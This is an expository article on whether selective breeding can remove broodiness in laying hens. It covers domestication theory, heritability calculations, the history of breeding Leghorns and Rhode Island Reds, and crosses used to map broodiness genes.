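# Broodiness and feather pecking in hens: can selective breeding eliminate a behaviour?

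## The claim that drives survive domestication, and how breeding can test it

Broodiness, or incubation behaviour, is a hen's persistent sitting on eggs. A broody hen also clucks and defends her nest. Brooding is a different behaviour, the care of chicks after they hatch. Feather pecking is non-aggressive pecking at the plumage of other birds, and it ranges from gentle nibbling to severe pecks that tear feathers out. Both broodiness and feather pecking cost egg producers money, because broody hens usually stop laying and severe peckers can leave their flockmates bare and wounded. Broodiness has almost disappeared in the White Leghorn, the breed from which most white-egg layers descend. Feather pecking remains a problem in commercial flocks, although Danish researchers have bred one line of Leghorns that feather-pecks more and another that feather-pecks less.

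Whether selective breeding can completely remove a behaviour and the drive to perform it matters to animal welfare as much as to genetics. Domestic hens descend from the red junglefowl, a wild forest bird of southern Asia. If a modern hen still has the junglefowl's drives, a cage that stops her acting on them may make her suffer, however many eggs she lays. Preventing a behaviour would not frustrate her if breeding had removed the drive behind it.

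### The persistence claim

The zoologist Brambell, who had chaired a British government inquiry into intensive livestock farming, made an early statement of the claim in *Professor Brambell's Address to the Society for Veterinary Ethology* (1967). He called it "quite astonishing" how far farm animals keep the behaviour patterns of their remote wild ancestors after thousands of years of domestication. He did not think behaviour was fixed, though. He remarked on how much strains of poultry differ in their readiness to fight, and complained that he saw little persistent effort to breed hens that were both docile and productive.

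Later writers repeat the claim in the form given by Price (1984), *Behavioral aspects of animal domestication*. This review of the biology of domestication concluded that it had changed how much and how readily animals respond, but not the kinds of response. Price thought that when a behaviour seemed to have gone, the usual reason was a higher response threshold, meaning that the animal needs stronger stimulation than it normally meets to respond. On this account, a hen that never sits might still do so if she had, say, a larger clutch or more days in contact with one. Price (1999), *Behavioral development in animals undergoing domestication*, repeats both points in nearly the same words.

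Mignon-Grasteau, Boissy and colleagues (2004), in *Genetics of adaptation and domestication in livestock*, adopted Price's view and cited as evidence that domestic pigs in a natural setting behave much as wild boar do. Their foraging examples also look like changes of degree. White Leghorns preferred free food to food mixed with litter, by 67% to 33%, and so were less inclined than junglefowl to work for food. Bantams, which are domestic but have not been selected for production, chose the litter as often as junglefowl did, which suggests that breeding for eggs caused the difference. But it cannot be the only cause, because crosses between Bantams and junglefowl visited more feed patches than pure Bantams (7.4 against 4.0).

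In the same review, however, Mignon-Grasteau and colleagues cite a comparison in which 87.5% of red junglefowl hens went broody but 0.0% of White Leghorns did, which is awkward for the claim that drives survive domestication. Either a raised threshold or the loss of the drive might explain why no Leghorns went broody, and these percentages alone cannot show which.

Such a case, if clean, would refute the strong claim that every drive of the wild ancestor persists in the domestic animal. It would not refute the weaker claim that most drives persist, which would fail only if breeders removed a good many of them. Price wrote that raised thresholds "usually" explain apparent losses, which commits him only to the weaker claim. Mignon-Grasteau and colleagues shift from the strong claim to the weaker one within a paragraph, writing first that behaviours did not disappear and then that domestic species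 can "probably in most cases" revert to ancestral behaviour.

Someone who holds the strong form of the claim can infer what a caged Leghorn lacks directly from what junglefowl do. The weak form supports only a presumption, which evidence about a particular behaviour in a particular breed can overturn. Some welfare scientists now doubt that the wild ancestor is the right standard at all. Cesarani and Pulina (2021), in *Farm Animals Are Long Away from Natural Behavior*, propose treating farm animals as partly human artefacts, and ask how far each behaviour has moved from the ancestral one. *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough* criticises the widespread use of natural behaviour as a measure of welfare, arguing that the practice has not kept up with six decades of research on behaviour.

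### Performance, motivation and capacity

"The behaviour has gone" can mean that hens no longer perform it in conditions that would normally prompt it, that they no longer want to perform it, or that they could not perform it under any conditions. Performance, motivation and capacity do not always change together. A hen may be able to sit on eggs but have no inclination to, or she may be inclined to sit but never do it because something stops her. Selection could conceivably damage the ability to sit but leave the urge, so that a hen searches for a nest and then cannot settle on it.

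The absence of a behaviour in a bare cage is not evidence of any of these losses. Brambell distinguished cages that lack the stimulus for a behaviour from cages that provide the stimulus but prevent the response. His example of the first was the battery cage, where a laying hen never develops the urge to sit because her eggs are taken away. His example of the second was a cage too low for a cockerel to stand upright and crow properly. He expected a missing stimulus to cause much less stress. A Leghorn and a junglefowl might both fail to sit in a battery cage, but this would not show whether either would sit if she kept her eggs.

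To show that hens no longer perform a behaviour, an experimenter has to give them what normally triggers it. For incubation, that means a nest, eggs that stay in it, and enough time. The experimenter also has to keep hens of an unselected breed in the same housing, because the effects of different surroundings can look like differences between breeds. Mignon-Grasteau and colleagues describe a comparison in which Limousine cattle kept a greater distance from people than Jersey cattle when each breed lived in its usual surroundings, but the difference disappeared when both grew up in similar extensive conditions.

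Motivation is harder to establish because nobody can observe it directly. Dawkins (1988), in *Behavioural deprivation*, proposed measuring how much a behaviour matters to an animal by how hard it will work, or how much it will give up, for the chance to do it. She thought the most reliable method was to shorten the time the animal has for everything and see which activities it protects. A broody junglefowl hen should work hard or give up a good deal to get back to her eggs. If Leghorns with the same nest and eggs do neither, and show no restlessness when they cannot reach them, the motivation has probably gone too. But *What do animals want* warns that researchers' own models shape what they test, for instance when they test only for things that present housing could supply.

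The long debate about behavioural needs concerns why motivation should matter separately from results. A behavioural need is a behaviour that an animal is motivated to perform even when its function is already met, and preventing it probably causes suffering. In the classical version, an internal drive builds up like water in a tank and may eventually spill over as a "vacuum activity", in which the animal performs the behaviour without a suitable stimulus. *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science* lists Dawkins among the critics of that version, along with Hughes and Duncan (1988) in *The notion of ethological 'need', models of motivation and animal welfare*. Other critics found it too rigid because behaviours differ in how much they depend on internal build-up and how much on external triggers. This difference matters for broodiness because, if contact with eggs starts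 the urge, as Brambell supposed, a hen without eggs may have no drive building up.

Studies of nest building before laying illustrate the kind of evidence that supports a behavioural need. Hughes, Duncan and Brown (1989), in *The performance of nest building by domestic hens*, gave hens a flat litter surface, a ready-made hollowed nest, or a ready-made nest with an egg in it. The hens gathered litter towards themselves and dropped it over their shoulders more in the ready-made nests than on the flat litter, and they rotated and scraped with their feet about as much in all three. Hens that built only to have a nest should have done less of this in the ready-made ones, and Hughes and colleagues inferred that performing the behaviour can be rewarding in itself. Duncan and Kite (1989), in *Nest site selection and nest-building behaviour in domestic fowl*, found that a pre-moulded nest satisfied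 hens as long as they could perform the movements in it, although most hens still preferred loose litter. A breeder who produced hens that built no nests would therefore also have to show that the hens no longer wanted to build them.

Selection can fail by removing the outward sign of a bad feeling while leaving the feeling itself. D'Eath, Conington and colleagues, in *Breeding for behavioural change in farm animals*, call the resulting animals "stoics". They cite a comparison of two strains of hens, one flighty and one docile. After a disturbance the flighty birds panicked, but their heart rate returned to normal sooner than that of the docile birds, which may have been too frightened to move. In silver foxes bred for tameness by the Russian geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, however, the internal state seems to have changed with the behaviour. Mignon-Grasteau and colleagues report that baseline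 cortisol, a stress hormone, was 36 nanomoles per litre in the tame foxes and 160 in wild ones, and that it also rose to a lower level under stress (87 against 234). Outward calm was therefore not a reliable guide to the animals' internal state, and only physiological measurements could distinguish the two cases.

A single Leghorn that sits on eggs until they hatch, whether after hormone injections or after weeks with a full nest, proves that her breed can still brood. Failed attempts can't quite prove that the breed has lost the ability, however many there are, because some untried treatment might have worked. The most an experimenter can do is show that treatments that reliably start broodiness in other breeds fail in Leghorns.

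### Heritability and the response to selection

Selective breeding acts on inherited differences between animals. Heritability, written h², is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is due to inherited differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is often modest for farm animal behaviour. In their review, D'Eath and colleagues put many estimates at around 0.1 to 0.4, similar to the heritability of traits that breeders already select for. They give about 0.13 for maternal behaviour in sheep, and Mignon-Grasteau and colleagues give 0.31 for Limousine cows. *Genetics of behavioural adaptation of livestock to farming conditions* (Canario, Mignon-Grasteau and colleagues, 2012) describes the genetic variation in livestock behaviour as considerable and notes that breeding programmes seldom use it. A behaviour may therefore persist on farms only because nobody has tried to remove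 it.

A behaviour that every hen performs alike can be wholly inherited and still have a heritability near zero, because there are no differences between hens for breeders to select. Imprecise measurement also lowers heritability, since it adds non-genetic variation.

The selection response, R, is the change in a population's average from one generation to the next caused by choosing the parents. The breeder's equation gives its expected size:

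R = h²S

Here S, the selection differential, is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the whole population's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hens in a flock average 10 feather pecks an hour, that the chosen parents come from families averaging 4, and that heritability is 0.2. For simplicity, assume each parent's own rate equals its family's average. Then S is −6, R is 0.2 × −6 = −1.2, and the daughters should average 8.8. Most of the parents' advantage came from luck and upbringing, so it does not pass to the chicks.

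Selecting for one trait may also change others that share genes with it, which is called a correlated response. D'Eath and colleagues reported that pigs with a genetic tendency to fight less when mixed with strangers also reacted less to being weighed, and piebald coats appeared among Belyaev's tame foxes. A breeder can therefore remove a behaviour without intending to, or weaken a whole group of related behaviours while selecting against one.

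### Why culling slows as broody hens become rare

Broodiness is a threshold trait, because a hen either sits or does not, whereas feather pecking can be counted in pecks per hour. Geneticists model threshold traits by assuming that each hen has an underlying tendency, that this tendency follows a bell curve across hens, and that hens above a cut-off show the behaviour. The cut-off is a point on a scale that compares hens with one another, while Price's response threshold is the amount of stimulation an individual hen needs. The two are related, because hens that need more stimulation will more often fall below the cut-off in any given housing.

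A breeder who culls broody hens sees only which side of the cut-off each bird is on. The selection intensity, i, measures the strength of this culling and equals S divided by the standard deviation of the tendency. Each generation, the tendency shifts by h² times i standard deviations. The illustrative figures below assume that the tendency has a heritability of 0.2 and that both parents are selected equally strongly.

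| Hens broody now | Hens kept for breeding | Selection intensity | Shift in the tendency (standard deviations) | Broody in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 1.40 | 0.28 | about 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.16 | about 44% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.35 | 0.07 | about 18% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.11 | 0.02 | about 4.8% |

When 80% of hens go broody, breeding only from the 20% that never sit changes the flock quickly, because their average tendency to sit is well below the flock's. When only 5% go broody, the 95% kept for breeding have almost the same average tendency as the full flock, and many of them are just under the cut-off and carry most of the same genes as the culled birds. If nothing else changed, going from 80% to 5% would take about thirty generations, and going from 5% to 1% would take more than sixty more. Real flocks would differ, because heritability and variation change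 under long selection. These figures also assume equal selection of both parents, which is optimistic. Cocks do not normally sit, so the breeder has to judge them by their sisters or daughters. If the breeder selects only the hens, the flock changes half as much each generation.

Under the same model, finding no broody hens is weak evidence that a flock has lost the capacity for broodiness. If one hen in a thousand goes broody, the flock's average lies about 3.1 standard deviations below the cut-off, and a sample of fifty hens will probably contain no broody bird. If that flock is moved to surroundings that raise every hen's tendency by one standard deviation, nearly 2% will go broody.

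Breeders can also select against a behaviour without relying on visible differences between animals. D'Eath and colleagues discuss proxy measures and genetic markers, which can rank animals that all look alike, provided someone checks the rankings against actual behaviour every two or three generations. Breeders may also select against broodiness unintentionally when they keep the hens that lay the most eggs. If the genes for laying without a pause overlap with the genes for not sitting, the tendency to sit will keep falling even after hens in the flock have stopped going broody.

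## How breeders reduced broodiness in laying flocks

A hen that is turning broody stays on the nest for longer each day after laying, until she stays there overnight. She then stops laying and sits on her clutch, leaving about once a day for just long enough to eat, drink and defecate. The chicks hatch after about three weeks. If someone takes the eggs away, she may keep sitting in the empty nest.

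*Broodiness*, a 2012 bulletin for farms from the meat-chicken breeding company Hubbard, lists the signs of a broody hen that workers should look for. After a few days of sitting, the hen's comb turns pale and shrinks, the opening between her pelvic bones narrows, and her breast loses its feathers, so that bare skin lies against the eggs. If a worker disturbs her, she ruffles her feathers, spreads her wings a little and squawks. Hubbard says a spell of broodiness lasts three to four weeks, occasionally longer, and expects the first cases soon after a flock's egg production peaks.

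### The cost in eggs

A hen that would otherwise lay five eggs a week loses 15 to 20 eggs in a spell of that length, and she then needs some time to start laying again. The US Department of Agriculture measured a similar loss in Rhode Island Red pullets (hens in their first laying year) at its experimental farm in Beltsville, Maryland. Pullets that went broody laid about two dozen fewer eggs in the year than those that did not, according to *Only Hens That Do Not Go Broody for Breeders*, a newspaper column of advice to farmers.

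Sitting may not account for all of that difference. *Lessen Broodiness of Hens*, another newspaper article based on the department's work, mentions that very broody pullets laid relatively few eggs even between broody spells. Such hens may be poorer layers for other reasons. If so, a breeder who only stopped them sitting would recover fewer eggs than the Beltsville comparison suggests.

A broody hen could still lay well. Taylor and Lerner (1938), in *Breeding for Egg Production*, printed the records of five hens that each laid about 200 eggs in thirteen months. One had gone broody four times. Another never went broody but was 305 days old when she laid her first egg, and a third laid nothing in December and January. Breeders who looked only at the yearly total would have valued all five equally, although their daughters would probably have had different faults.

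### Hatching eggs without broody hens

In the wild, a hen that never sits leaves no chicks, so any inherited tendency not to sit disappears with her. A farmer can keep her line going by putting her eggs under a hen of another breed. This can maintain a few non-sitting flocks, but a broody hen covers only about a dozen eggs, sits only when inclined to, and lays nothing while she sits. Egyptian hatcheries had warmed eggs in large ovens since antiquity, and in the late nineteenth century manufacturers began to sell lamp-heated incubators to ordinary farmers. The first non-sitting breeds could therefore have survived without artificial incubation, but farmers needed it to give up broody hens altogether.

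Once a farmer uses an incubator, natural selection for sitting stops, and weak selection against it may begin unintentionally, because hens that never stop laying to sit supply more of the eggs that are incubated. In an invented example, half the hens in a flock go broody and lay 150 eggs each, while the other half lay 174 each. The second half supply about 54% of the eggs and, if the farmer incubates eggs all year, about 54% of the next generation.

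The effect would be smaller where farmers hatched chicks only in early spring. *Broodiness Inherited*, a newspaper item based on the farm paper *Rural New Yorker*, gives late spring and summer as the natural broody season, by which time hens would already have laid the eggs for an early hatch. Its unnamed authority nevertheless held that artificial rearing had made the desire to raise young uncertain, and added that poultrymen weeded out the hens that sat most often, so poultrymen were also selecting deliberately.

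### How the Leghorn became a non-sitter

The Leghorn had almost stopped sitting before scientists began to measure broodiness. Taylor and Lerner wrote that long before there was a commercial poultry industry, people knew that Mediterranean fowl laid better than Asian fowl. Breeders developed the Leghorn, the Minorca and the Ancona from the Mediterranean birds. In the nineteenth century they also crossed Mediterranean fowl with Asian breeds, or with mongrels, to make the American and English breeds. The heavy Asian breeds were notorious sitters, which may be why American breeds such as the Rhode Island Red and the Plymouth Rock still had many broody hens when the Leghorn had almost none.

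In 1920, Punnett and Bailey's *Genetic Studies in Poultry. II. Inheritance of Egg-Colour and Broodiness* cited a 1905 report that treated the White Leghorn and the Houdan, a French breed, as "non-sitting breeds". Punnett and Bailey had also never seen a hen go broody in a strain of Brown Leghorns that the geneticist William Bateson acquired in 1900–01, or among their own Hamburghs, another breed that lays white eggs.

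The early breeders who shaped the Leghorn had no accurate egg records for individual hens, because the trapnest, a nest box that shuts behind a hen so that her keeper knows which eggs are hers, was invented only towards the end of the nineteenth century. They could see which hens sat, though, and may have eaten or sold those birds. Or they may have kept the hens that seemed to lay for longest, and lost the sitters as a side effect.

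Chance could also have played a part. Bateson's Brown Leghorns were already closely inbred when he got them, and in a small inbred flock a trait can become universal, or vanish, without anyone selecting for it. But chance alone doesn't explain well why the Leghorn, the Hamburgh and the Houdan are all non-sitters, unless the three breeds inherited the trait from the same ancestors. Neither Taylor and Lerner nor Punnett and Bailey give a count of broody Leghorns from before the loss, so we can't calculate from their accounts how long the loss took or how much of it was deliberate.

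### Selecting for eggs and selecting against sitting

Choosing hens by their yearly egg total selects against broodiness indirectly, and at first it worked badly. At the end of the nineteenth century, Gowell, a researcher at the Maine Agricultural Experiment Station, bred one line of Barred Plymouth Rocks from the better layers in a flock and another from the poorer ones. According to Taylor and Lerner, he had no way to judge the cocks, and after some years the two lines laid about equally well. His successor, Raymond Pearl, improved the flock by choosing hens for their winter egg production and judging breeding birds by the performance of their offspring.

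Indirect selection grew stronger as breeders set higher targets. Taylor and Lerner wrote that by the early twentieth century breeders were trying to produce hens that laid 300 eggs a year. Such a hen has only 65 days without an egg. Two or three broody spells of the length Hubbard gives would use up all of them, and she would have to lay every day for the rest of the year. A breeder who picked only 300-egg hens would rarely pick a broody one, even if he ignored sitting.

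H. D. Goodale, a biologist at the Massachusetts Agricultural Experiment Station, made direct selection easier by splitting the egg record into parts that breeders could track and select on separately. Taylor and Lerner list five that mattered: the age at which a pullet starts to lay, whether she pauses in winter, whether she goes broody, how late in the year she keeps laying, and how fast she lays when laying.

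*The Inheritance of Productivity in Farm Live Stock* tabulates 2,300 hens by how many of these desirable characters each one had. The 31 hens with none of them laid 149 eggs a year on average, and the 371 with all five laid 252. Each step from two characters up to five added 25 to 27 eggs, which is close to the two dozen that separated broody from non-broody pullets at Beltsville. Indirect selection therefore works eventually, because the best layers tend to have most of the five characters, so most of them will be non-broody.

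### The Massachusetts experiment

Goodale's station kept Rhode Island Reds, a breed in which some hens went broody and others did not. In 1920, he, Ruby Sanborn and Donald White published the station's data on how broodiness is inherited. According to *Lessen Broodiness of Hens*, the average hen in the flock went broody 8.88 times a year before selection began and 0.80 times a year after five years of strict selection.

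That is a fall of 91%, but the starting figure may be wrong because the surviving newspaper copy is badly printed. Nearly nine spells of three to four weeks would take up about 27 to 36 weeks of the year. Poultry keepers could shorten a spell by shutting the hen away from the nests, so nine are possible, but 3.88 seems more plausible.

The breeder's equation gives a rough idea of how heritable broodiness would have to be for selection alone to produce such a fall. Take the most favourable case, in which every hen chosen for breeding never goes broody and every cock comes from a family that never does. The parents' average is then zero, and the flock's average falls by a fraction h² in each generation. Five years allow at most five generations, so:

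8.88 × (1 − h²)⁵ = 0.80, which gives h² ≈ 0.38

With a starting point of 3.88, the estimated heritability is about 0.27. This assumes perfect selection, which no real breeder achieves, so the true heritability would have to be higher for either starting point, perhaps above the usual range for farm animal behaviour. Either broodiness was unusually heritable in this flock, or something besides selection helped to reduce it.

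Better management, rather than selection, may explain a fall in broodiness. Taylor and Lerner report a dispute over a flock at Cornell University. Hall bred one line for high egg production and another for low over twenty years, and concluded that selection had raised production. Petrov objected that laying improved in both lines after the first four years, so better conditions were probably the cause. The same objection applies to any single flock in which broodiness falls from year to year, because workers who collect eggs more often or break up broody hens sooner will also record fewer broody spells.

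The station was also changing several traits at once. According to *Yearly Egg Laying Period*, another newspaper report, Goodale credited the choice of early-laying pullets with lengthening the flock's laying period by an average of 58 days and raising its yearly average from 121 eggs to 185. Less sitting may have contributed to the increase, but earlier laying and shorter winter breaks must have too.

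F. A. Hays, who continued the breeding work after Goodale, compared two lines selected in opposite directions. *Characteristics of non-broody and intense broody lines of Rhode Island Reds* (Hays, 1933) described one line of hens that did not go broody and another that went broody intensely. If the two lines lived under the same management, the difference between them is much stronger evidence for inheritance than the falling average in Goodale's flock, because good housing or feed should affect both. Hays published another bulletin on the inheritance of broodiness in 1940.

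### Why some broody hens escaped selection

A hen's first laying year does not reliably show whether she will go broody later. Punnett and Bailey at first kept each hen only for her pullet year and classed her as non-broody if she showed no inclination to sit. It took them several years to realise that such a hen "might become a reliable broody the following season". They also found hens that went broody as pullets but not a year later. *Lessen Broodiness of Hens* likewise reports hens that first went broody in their second or third laying season. A breeder who mates pullets at the end of their first year will therefore unknowingly breed from some that go broody later.

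The Massachusetts station partly remedied this by judging families, since a hen's sisters can reveal a tendency she has not yet shown. According to a summary in *Breeding* (1930) of a 1928 bulletin by Hays and Sanborn, the station had bred its flock from pedigrees since 1913, mostly for high egg production. Among birds hatched from 1922 to 1926, it culled only whole families and never removed individual pullets from the laying house. Leaving those pullets in the house also lets a breeder see a family's full record, including the birds he would have liked to discard.

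Breeders also had difficulty deciding how broody a hen had to be before they culled her. Punnett and Bailey found many grades between hens that sit reliably every year and hens that never show any inclination to sit. According to *Lessen Broodiness of Hens*, slightly broody hens in the Massachusetts work had about the same proportion of broody offspring as hens that never sat. If that is right, breeders gained almost nothing by culling a hen for a single short spell of broodiness, and would have done better to concentrate on the frequent sitters.

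Non-broody hens could also have broody daughters, which *The Inheritance of Productivity in Farm Live Stock* gives as the reason broodiness is so hard to eliminate completely from a flock. Culling also generally reduces a trait more slowly as the trait grows rare. Claims of success from the period are fairly consistent with these difficulties. The Beltsville advice was that a few years of culling would "materially reduce" broodiness, and the strongest claim in *Shorten Broody Period by Feeding Liberally* is that some breeders had "practically" eliminated it.

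### Broodiness in present-day flocks

Romanov (1999) writes that most common breeds still go broody, with the White Leghorn as the exception. Brown-egg layers descend largely from the Rhode Island Red and other American breeds, so they started out far broodier than white-egg layers. Later selection reduced their broodiness to its present low level, though an occasional brown hen still goes broody. Turkeys have changed less, and farms that keep turkey hens for breeding still have to watch for broody hens and move them away from the nests.

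Hubbard says that in a well-managed flock of broiler breeders, the parent birds of meat chickens, broody hens should make up at most 0.2% to 0.3% after a few weeks. This is a target for farmers, not a survey finding. If it means the share of hens sitting at any one time, the total over the laying period would be larger. For example, if workers catch each broody hen quickly and her spell lasts a week, a flock at that level would have six to nine spells per hundred hens over thirty weeks of laying.

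Hubbard tells its customers that selection has reduced broody behaviour, but that the physiological mechanism remains in the hen's genome and certain conditions can trigger it. The company attributes broodiness to stress, acting through the hormone prolactin, and lists causes such as heat, underfeeding and crowded nests. Some of the listed causes have little to do with stress. Hubbard warns that hens may go broody if workers collect eggs so seldom that the hens can see and feel them underneath, or if the hens can stay in the nests at night. These are the ordinary conditions for incubation, and they are consistent with Brambell's view that a caged hen feels no urge to sit because her eggs disappear.

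The remedies work on the same conditions. Hubbard recommends closing the nests two to three hours before the lights go out during peak production, and checking every nest at the end of each day. It also recommends moving any broody hen to a bright, well-ventilated pen with no nest or litter for five to seven days, or to a cage for a week. The bulletin allows about 550 square centimetres per bird in the cage, less than a sheet of A4 paper, and one version of the treatment leaves her without food or water for 36 to 48 hours. The treatment deliberately frustrates a hen that still wants to sit. Selection has spared most of the flock this treatment by leaving only a few hens broody, but it doesn't help the hens that still become broody.

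Hubbard also suggests culling hens that have been through the pen two or three times, partly because they may encourage others to sit. On most farms this doesn't affect later generations of breeding hens, because the chicks of broiler breeders are raised for meat. Only the breeding company can select against broodiness in the flocks that produce future parent stock.

Hubbard's evidence from broilers can't show whether White Leghorns, a breed without broody hens, still have the mechanism for broodiness. Breeders have selected broilers chiefly for growth and meat, and much less strongly for laying than they have selected White Leghorns. Broody hens still turn up in the flocks of Hubbard's customers, so the mechanism survives in that stock.

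The question matters more in practice as farms move from cages to barns and aviaries. A cage-free hen has a nest box, often dimly lit, and may find eggs that other hens have laid in the litter. But most modern nest boxes have sloping floors, so eggs roll away soon after laying, and many close automatically at night. A brown-egg flock in such a barn is therefore exposed to some of the triggers on Hubbard's list and protected from others.

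### What laying without a break costs the hen

A junglefowl hen lays a small clutch, then stops for weeks to sit on the eggs and rear the chicks. A modern laying hen lays an egg on most days for a year or more. Each shell contains about two grams of calcium, and she takes part of it from medullary bone, a store that forms inside her leg bones when she starts to lay. While she keeps laying, her body also breaks down the structural bone that carries her weight and rebuilds little of it until she stops. Her skeleton therefore tends to weaken the longer she lays.

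The most common injury is a fracture of the keel, the ridge of the breastbone to which the flight muscles attach. In surveys of commercial flocks, half the hens or more often have broken keels by the end of the laying period. Continuous laying is one of the causes. When German researchers used a hormone implant to stop hens from laying, the treated birds had a lower risk of keel fracture than hens that kept laying. Falls and collisions with perches also cause fractures, so a hen in an aviary may be more likely to break her keel than a caged hen that lays as many eggs.

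The loss of broodiness only partly explains the strain on hens' bones. It removed one natural break from laying, but Goodale's successors also selected for hens that started laying earlier, didn't pause in winter and stopped later. A hen that went broody once a year but otherwise laid like a modern hybrid would still put most of the same strain on her bones. Sitting isn't a complete rest either, because a broody hen eats little and loses weight, which Hubbard advises she may need to regain afterwards.

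## What crosses between broody and non-broody hens reveal

Geneticists can estimate how many genes contribute to a loss of broodiness by crossing a broody breed with a non-broody one and counting how many of the descendants sit on eggs. A breeder can't tell this from watching broodiness fall in one flock. The first generation of a cross is the F1, the offspring of F1 parents are the F2, and the offspring of F1 birds mated to one of the original breeds are a backcross. An F1 hen has one set of chromosomes from each breed. In the F2 and the backcross, the two breeds' versions of each gene (its alleles) come together in new combinations. The more alleles a hen needs in order to sit, the fewer of these later hens will have all of them.

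### Three early theories

Punnett and Bailey found that F1 hens generally went broody. The broody alleles must therefore be largely dominant, meaning that one copy, from one parent, is enough to produce the behaviour. The proportion of broody F2 hens varied greatly between crosses, whereas a single dominant gene should make three-quarters of them broody in every cross. Punnett and Bailey called broodiness "a highly complex character". They also found that both cocks and hens pass it on, and that breeders could separate it from brown eggshells, so a non-broody brown-egg layer was possible.

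Hays's work on Rhode Island Reds led to a more definite theory, that a hen goes broody only if she has at least one copy of each of two dominant genes, A and C (*The Inheritance of Productivity in Farm Live Stock*). If a breed with both genes is crossed with one that has neither, every F1 hen should be broody, and so should 9 in 16 of the F2 hens (¾ × ¾).

The theory also explained why, as nineteenth-century poultry keepers reported, crosses between two non-sitting breeds often sat well. If one breed had lost A and the other C, each would supply the gene the other lacked, and all the daughters would be broody. Breeds that had lost the same gene would have only non-broody daughters. In a Japanese trial in the 1950s, White Leghorn cocks and Plymouth Rock hens of a non-broody strain produced 29 daughters, and none went broody.

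The Japanese geneticist Yuichi Saeki proposed in 1957 that the main gene for broodiness lies on the Z chromosome, one of the two sex chromosomes in birds. A cock has two Z chromosomes, while a hen has one Z from her father and a W from her mother. If Saeki was right, a crossbred hen's broodiness should depend mostly on her father's breed.

Saeki and Inoue (1979), in *Body Growth, Egg Production, Broodiness, Age at First Egg and Egg Size*, reported such a pattern in crosses between White Leghorns and red junglefowl. Of the pure junglefowl hens, 87% went broody. Of the crossbred hens, 63.0% did if their father was a junglefowl, but only 11.1% if he was a Leghorn. The mothers' influence is unlikely to explain this difference, because the daughters of the broody junglefowl hens went broody less often. But Saeki and Inoue kept each hen in an individual cage, which makes it hard to tell whether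 she would sit on eggs.

### Testing for a gene on the Z chromosome

Romanov, Talbot and colleagues (2002), in *Genetic control of incubation behavior in the domestic hen*, tested Saeki's theory on White Leghorns and a broody line of bantams. They kept the hens in floor pens with hard-boiled eggs in the nests and used lighting to start a 28-week laying cycle. Hens that did not sit in the first cycle went through a second.

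| Father × mother | Hens that sat | Predicted by a dominant gene on the Z | Predicted by one dominant gene on another chromosome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bantam × bantam | 22 of 28 (78.6%) | – | – |
| Leghorn × Leghorn | 0 of 28 (0%) | – | – |
| Leghorn × bantam | 45 of 73 (61.6%) | 0% | 78.6% |
| Bantam × Leghorn | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| F1 cock × Leghorn | 6 of 103 (5.8%) | 39.3% | 39.3% |

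If the broody gene were on the Z chromosome, no hen with a Leghorn father and a bantam mother should sit, because her only Z is a Leghorn one. A hen from the reverse cross has only a bantam Z, so she should sit 78.6% of the time, assuming that hens with the gene sit as often as pure bantams. The two crosses should therefore differ by almost 80 percentage points, but their observed rates did not differ significantly.

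The F1 cocks used for the backcross had Leghorn fathers and bantam mothers, so each had one Leghorn Z and one bantam Z. Each daughter inherits one of the two at random, so half should have the bantam Z. If 78.6% of that half sat, about 40 of the 103 hens would have sat (0.5 × 78.6% = 39.3%), but only six did.

The corrected table in Romanov and colleagues' *Erratum to "Genetic Control of Incubation Behavior in the Domestic Hen"* (2003) also tests a single dominant gene on an autosome, which is any chromosome other than a sex chromosome. Such a gene would explain why the two F1 crosses were alike. But half of the backcross hens should inherit it, so this theory also predicts that 39.3% of them would sit, half the bantams' 78.6%. The F1 hens sat somewhat less than the bantams did and less than the theory predicts, but this is weaker evidence because the bantam figure comes from only 28 birds.

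Romanov and colleagues proposed instead that at least two dominant autosomal genes are involved, one causing broodiness and the other inhibiting it. But two genes would still produce too many broody hens in the backcross. If two genes on different chromosomes accounted for the whole difference between the breeds, a quarter of the backcross hens would have the same combination as the F1 hens, and roughly 60% of that quarter should be broody, as in the F1. Those hens alone would make 15% of the backcross broody, regardless of what effects the two genes had. Three genes would give at least 7.5%, which is close enough to the observed 5.8% for chance to explain the difference. The same calculation is evidence against Hays's theory, at least for this cross.

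One of the three or more genes could still be on the Z chromosome. *Genetics of broodiness in poultry* (Romanov, 2001) left that possibility open. If junglefowl and bantams have different versions of such a gene, Saeki and Inoue's result need not conflict with the later one.

### Mapping the genes in a Leghorn and Silkie cross

Counting broody hens gives a rough idea of how many genes are involved, but not where they are. In *Genetic loci inherited from hens lacking maternal behaviour*, Basheer, Haley and colleagues (2015) looked for the genes by crossing White Leghorns with Silkies, an ornamental breed reputed to be good sitters. At 16 weeks, the F1 and F2 hens moved to floor pens in groups of six or seven, and their daily light increased from 8 to 16 hours. The nest boxes contained wood shavings and hard-boiled eggs. A hen counted as incubating if, for two days in a row, she stayed on the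 nest when challenged, raised her feathers and clucked.

None of the Leghorns sat, but 90.5% of the Silkies and 97% of the F1 hens did. By the end of the test, 46% of the 276 F2 hens had sat persistently, 28% had clucked or raised their feathers without sitting persistently, and 26% had shown no signs of broodiness. Some parts of the behaviour can therefore appear without the rest.

The number of genes inferred from these figures depends on whether the partial group counts as broody. If it does, 74% of the F2 were broody, almost exactly what one dominant gene would produce (three-quarters of 97%, or 73%). If only full sitters count, the figure is 46%, below the 55% that Hays's two genes would produce and closer to the 41% expected from three. Early geneticists could have reached different theories from the same hens by setting different standards for broodiness.

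To locate the genes, Basheer and colleagues read about 300 DNA markers spread across the chromosomes. At each marker, an F2 hen has two Leghorn copies, two Silkie copies or one of each. If these three groups differ in how much they sit, a gene near the marker probably affects sitting. Over the whole test, each hen scored 1 for full incubation, 2 for partial or 3 for none, so a lower average means more sitting. The researchers separately analysed which hens had begun to sit between 25 and 30 weeks of age.

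| Region | Measure | Two Leghorn copies | One of each | Two Silkie copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromosome 1 | Average score | 1.89 | 1.82 | 1.37 |
| Chromosome 5 | Average score | 1.70 | 1.97 | 1.62 |
| Chromosome 18 | Average score | 1.74 | 1.91 | 1.98 |
| Chromosome 19 | Average score | 1.89 | 1.65 | 1.91 |
| E22C19W28 (markers not yet placed on a chromosome) | Average score | 1.56 | 1.94 | 1.96 |
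| Chromosome 8 | Sitting by 30 weeks | 9% | 7% | 21% |

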